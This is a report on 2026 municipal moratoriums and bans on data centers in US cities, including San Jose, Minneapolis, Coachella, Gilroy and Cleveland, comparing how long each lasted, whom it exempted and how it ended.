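| Minneapolis | May | Six months | Most data centers; smaller ones allowed downtown | Smaller downtown projects could continue | Ended 21 November without new rules |
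| Seattle | Mid-2026 | One year | Over 20 megavolt-amperes (about 20 MW) | Unclear for one filed 11 days earlier | In force |
| Cleveland | July | Three months | Standalone data centers | City stopped reviewing them | Council planned to extend to early 2027 |
| Hillsboro | July | 120 days | Data centers that are a main use of a site | Could continue | Due to end 24 November unless extended |
| Palm Springs | August or September | 45 days | Data centers | None named | Due to end by the end of October unless extended |
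| Gilroy | September | Normally 45 days | New data centers | Amazon's had already gone through | Due to end 29 October unless extended |
| Oakland | October | 45 days | New and expanded data centers | No permits | Extended to October 2027 |
| San Diego | October | 45 days | Data centers | One proposal prompted the pause | Due to end about 11 December |
| San Jose | November | Until the standards pass | Data centers of any size | Wait, then face the new rules | Vote due 8 December |

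### Short pauses became long ones

Oakley's council voted 5–0 in May to extend its moratorium (Contra Costa News, 2026). The City of Oakley's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) proposed adding 10 months and 15 days, one of the two extensions that California law allows. Oakland's council voted unanimously in November to extend its own moratorium by ten and a half months while planners study options that include an outright ban (Yassin, 2026, *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/15/2026*).

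Cities in other states did much the same:

- **Reno** extended its pause in June to 31 August 2027, or until it adopts new rules, according to Solis (2026), in *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium, promises effort is not political*.
- **Lexington, Kentucky,** paused in June and in October extended the pause to October 2027, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington*.
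- **Charlotte** voted unanimously in October for an extension. Council members were waiting mainly for the state to act, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). The new pause runs through October 2027, according to Alex (2026), in *Charlotte Extends Data Center Moratorium Until 2027*.

These extensions are weak evidence that councils secretly wanted a ban, because writing rules takes much longer than 45 days. El Paso needed nearly six months and Tucson a year, and Oakley expected to need until the end of 2026, Russell reported in *East Bay city hits pause on data center development*. A California city's initial moratorium can't last more than 45 days, so a council that hasn't started writing rules will almost certainly have to extend it.

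Cleveland's original proposal would have paused new data centers until May 2027, but a council committee cut the pause to three months, Signal Cleveland reported. The City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) gave an end date of 16 October, with an extension of up to three months allowed. Four days before that date, *Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers* (Castele, 2026) reported a councilmember's estimate that the city needed another 90 days to write its rules. The council was set to grant the extension, according to *Cleveland City Council Set to Extend Data Center Moratorium to Early 2027* (Oprea, 2026).

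Bloomington, Illinois's extension should worry San Jose developers most, because it shows that draft regulations can still fail at the last stage. Seils (2026) reported in *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years* that the planning commission held two long hearings on the city's draft, after which the council unanimously extended its pause on data centers above 5 megawatts by two years. San Jose's draft was in better shape. Chu reported that the city's Planning Commission had unanimously recommended the standards, although with a change to who approves projects.

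Several other pauses were close to their end dates. On 17 November, the day San Jose adopted its pause, Hillsboro's council was scheduled to vote on extending its own by up to six months, according to Focal News' *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). Oklahoma City's pause lasts until 31 December unless the council changes its zoning code sooner, according to the City of Oklahoma City's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Palm Springs probably needed an extension, because its planners expected to consult residents in the fall and its 45-day pause left little time to write rules afterward.

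Some pauses do very little. The council in Hood River, Oregon, renewed a resolution that Walker described as "largely symbolic" in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*. If San Jose's pause is only a pledge, it has a similar legal weakness, though San Jose has applications to hold back.

### From a pause to a ban

Coachella, a desert city in Southern California, adopted a 45-day pause in June, then a 10-month pause, and then a permanent ban, all within a few months. KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers as opposition swells* describes months of door-to-door organizing against Stronghold Power Systems' proposed data center campus. The council also ended a utility agreement that the project depended on. "We are the policymakers fixing what we did wrong," Mayor Frank Figueroa told KVCR. The ban covers large data centers used for AI and exempts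 some small ones.

Monterey Park also paused data centers before banning them. In June, 86.3% of its voters supported the ban, according to TechRadar's *'Who wouldn't want a large-scale industrial polluter sitting in their backyard?'*, which cites The Guardian. Figueroa wants a vote in Coachella too, because a future council would find it harder to reverse a voter-approved ban.

Hayward, across the bay from San Francisco, considered a ban in September. The mayor and two councilmembers asked the council to have staff draft zoning changes prohibiting new data centers, according to the City of Hayward's *Hayward Council to consider move to ban data centers*. If the council agreed, it would still have had to vote on the finished ordinance. The proposal also called for the city to monitor data centers it had already approved.

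San Jose would give up more than Coachella did by banning data centers, because it has several applications under review and an agreement with PG&E to power more data centers. But Coachella also had an agreement, and its council still changed course after residents organized.

### Gilroy acts after Amazon's project

Gilroy, a small city about 30 miles south of San Jose in the same county, temporarily banned new data centers while officials worked to fix the city's approval process. An Amazon data center had gone through that process without public input, according to *Gilroy council approves temporary ban on new data centers* (Albanese, 2026).

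Gilroy's city council voted unanimously on 14 September for a citywide moratorium on new data centers. Gilroy Dispatch's *Gilroy City Council adopts moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reported that staff would use the time to write zoning, siting, development and operating standards for data centers. San Jose had ordered its own standards three months earlier.

City staff in California can often approve a building without a hearing if the zoning already allows its intended use. Many zoning codes were written before anyone worried about data centers. In Palm Springs, planning director Chris Hadwin said the code was "sort of silent" on them, and Oakley's code neither defined nor regulated them. If a code doesn't mention data centers, staff may have to treat one as a warehouse or an office. Something similar may have happened in Gilroy.

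Gilroy's moratorium came too late to give residents a say on the Amazon project that made people want one. A moratorium can stop new applications, but it normally can't stop a project that already has a vested right to proceed.

San Jose is less likely to repeat this exact mistake, because a new data center there needs a public hearing. But the city sent notices only to nearby owners and tenants before it approved the Holger Way project in July, so a hearing alone may not be enough.

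Gilroy's initial 45-day moratorium would have ended on 29 October. Extending it takes a four-fifths vote, which the council should reach easily, since it was unanimous in September.

### Minneapolis runs out of time

Minneapolis is the clearest example of a large city whose pause has lasted its full term. On 21 May, the council voted 8–5 for a six-month moratorium so that staff could study energy, water, noise and effects on neighborhoods. Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) reported that it applied to data centers of more than 350,000 square feet and let smaller ones go ahead downtown. Longworth's *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council* (2026) reported a second vote on 25 June. This was probably the final passage of the same measure, since the pause ended six months after the May vote.

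Councilmember Michael Rainville opposed the pause because he expected data centers to help fill downtown's many empty offices. Mayor Jacob Frey was also wary of turning away projects that could bring in tax revenue. Some councilmembers and a vocal group of residents wanted no new data centers of any size. Several dozen people rallied for a ban outside City Hall two days before the November vote, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026).

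Minneapolis staff finished a set of rules in time. On 12 November the council passed them 7–6, but only after adding a requirement that the council approve every new data center. The rules also limited data centers to existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Councilmember Aurin Chowdhury wanted case-by-case votes so that the council could consider what each data center would be used for, such as AI surveillance. Councilmember Jamal Osman had warned that the mayor would veto them.

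Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the regulations. He said case-by-case approval would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to a ban in practice, but that he would sign the version staff had originally presented. An override needed nine of 13 votes and failed on 20 November (MPR News, *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month*, 2026). The moratorium expired the next day with no new rules (McBride, *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*, 2026).

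The planning commission is due to hold a hearing on new rules on 14 December, and the council plans a final vote on 17 December. That leaves a gap of at least 26 days. Few developers could get a project approved in that time, but the gap will have no clear end if the mayor and council disagree again.

Almost everyone at City Hall wanted some regulation, but the city ended up with none. The councilmembers who held out for the strictest version got less protection, at least for a few weeks, than the staff's rules would have provided.

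San Jose faced a similar dispute in December because its Planning Commission also wanted to change who approves data centers. But San Jose's mayor has no veto, so six councilmembers can settle the question. The council could also avoid Minneapolis's problem by adopting the standards first and leaving the debate over approvals for later.

### How San Jose's pause compares

San Jose planned a three-week pause, the shortest in the table. Its council had ordered the standards in June and waited until they were nearly finished before it stopped approvals. Most of the other cities paused first and then worked out their rules.

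San Jose's sequence of work is easier on developers and makes an extension less likely, but it meant that projects could still be approved under the old rules from June to November. A pause that began with the June order would have lasted six months, about as long as the one in Minneapolis, and would have applied to the 20-megawatt Holger Way project.

San Jose's pause applies to data centers of any size, unlike the pauses in Seattle and Bloomington, which let smaller ones proceed. But it seems to exclude large energy-use projects such as Google's in Alviso.

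Hillsboro, a center of the industry near Portland, Oregon, avoided that problem. Its pause applies when data center or battery storage use accounts for more than 20% of a site's floor space, construction value or electrical capacity, or for more than 20 megawatts, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026). If servers used 21 of the 250 megawatts at a site like Google's, the site would meet that test whatever its owner called it. Cleveland, by contrast, exempted companies' in-house data centers.

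### Exemptions and last-minute applications

A moratorium can still allow a lot of growth. Seattle's applies to new data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes, but lets each of roughly 30 existing ones expand by up to that amount, GeekWire reported. They are unlikely to all expand that much, but if they did, they would add about 600 megavolt-amperes, compared with a combined maximum of 369 megawatts for the five proposals that originally alarmed the city.

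Councils have also exempted some projects from their moratoriums. Tulsa exempted a proposal called Project Anthem, according to OK Energy Today's *Tulsa adopts moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Inver Grove Heights, a suburb of St. Paul, Minnesota, adopted a one-year moratorium and then exempted a 55,000-square-foot data center already in development, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026). Hillsboro let every project with an existing application continue. San Jose's critics had reason to ask about pending projects, since other cities often let them proceed.

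Some evidence also supports the fear that developers will hurry to apply before a pause. The data center company Digital Realty filed plans for a site in downtown Seattle 11 days before the council voted, and it was unclear whether the moratorium could stop the project. In Cleveland, a developer applied to build a $1.6 billion, 150-megawatt campus a week after a councilmember proposed a one-year moratorium, according to WYSU's *Cleveland rejects permit for hyperscale data center in Slavic Village* (2026). Both companies must have been planning for months, so the timing could be a coincidence, but a public debate about a pause gives any developer who is nearly ready a reason to file.

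### Whether developers left

Cleveland rejected the developer's permit on 14 May, two months before the city council approved its moratorium. In Oakley, JB2 Partners withdrew its data center plan after residents objected, before the council paused such projects. In Minneapolis, a developer dropped plans to buy a former newspaper printing plant next to apartment buildings after a public backlash. In all three cases, opposition or an ordinary permit decision seems to have mattered more than a moratorium.

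Coachella offers the strongest evidence that a pause led to lost investment. Scott Bailey, chief executive of the developer Stronghold, wrote to the city that the first phase of the company's project alone could have brought in $54 million a year for public bodies, including schools and the local water district. That is the developer's estimate, and the city's share would have been much smaller, but losing even a fraction of the total could matter to a small city. KVCR did not report whether Stronghold had found another site, so the project may have moved to a neighboring city or been dropped.

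The most widely cited national count comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

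The $130 billion total includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, although The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) describes the whole sum as "blocked" in its headline. A project that opens three months late counts for its full value, about $1.7 billion on average, just like one that a developer abandons. By that method, San Jose's pause could add six projects to the list even if it delays each of them only slightly.

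The count also covers a period before nearly all the pauses in the table began. It measures how much trouble opponents were causing developers, but can't show how much more a moratorium adds. Its main figures don't show how many projects moved to another city.

*California Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, is better suited to showing whether pauses drive developers away because it starts with the pauses. It records each pause's legal basis, cause, affected projects and outcome. Its spring entry for Oakley lists only the project that had already dropped its data center. An inventory like this could eventually answer the question, but most of the pauses are less than a year old.

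California was already having trouble attracting data centers. Its share of national capacity, about 5%, could fall to 1% as other states approve projects faster, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story that Russell summarized. Jerry Inguagiato of the real estate firm CBRE blamed high electricity prices and long waits for grid connections. If investment in San Jose falls after the pause, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop the pause caused.

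### State and federal action

States have been more willing to pause data centers themselves, or to change the incentives for building them, than to tell cities what to do. New York has enacted a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project in Jay, a town that lost jobs when its mill closed, Broadband Breakfast reported.

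Oregon has temporarily stopped data centers from entering new "enterprise zone" agreements, which give companies tax breaks for investing in certain areas. Developers can still build there if the city allows it, but at a higher cost. Hillsboro has a separate moratorium that covers only land use.

The U.S. Senate approved a bill in November to speed up permitting reviews and make data centers pay for their energy costs, according to an MPR News headline. Faster federal reviews would not by themselves override the zoning powers that let San Jose and most of these other cities pause projects.
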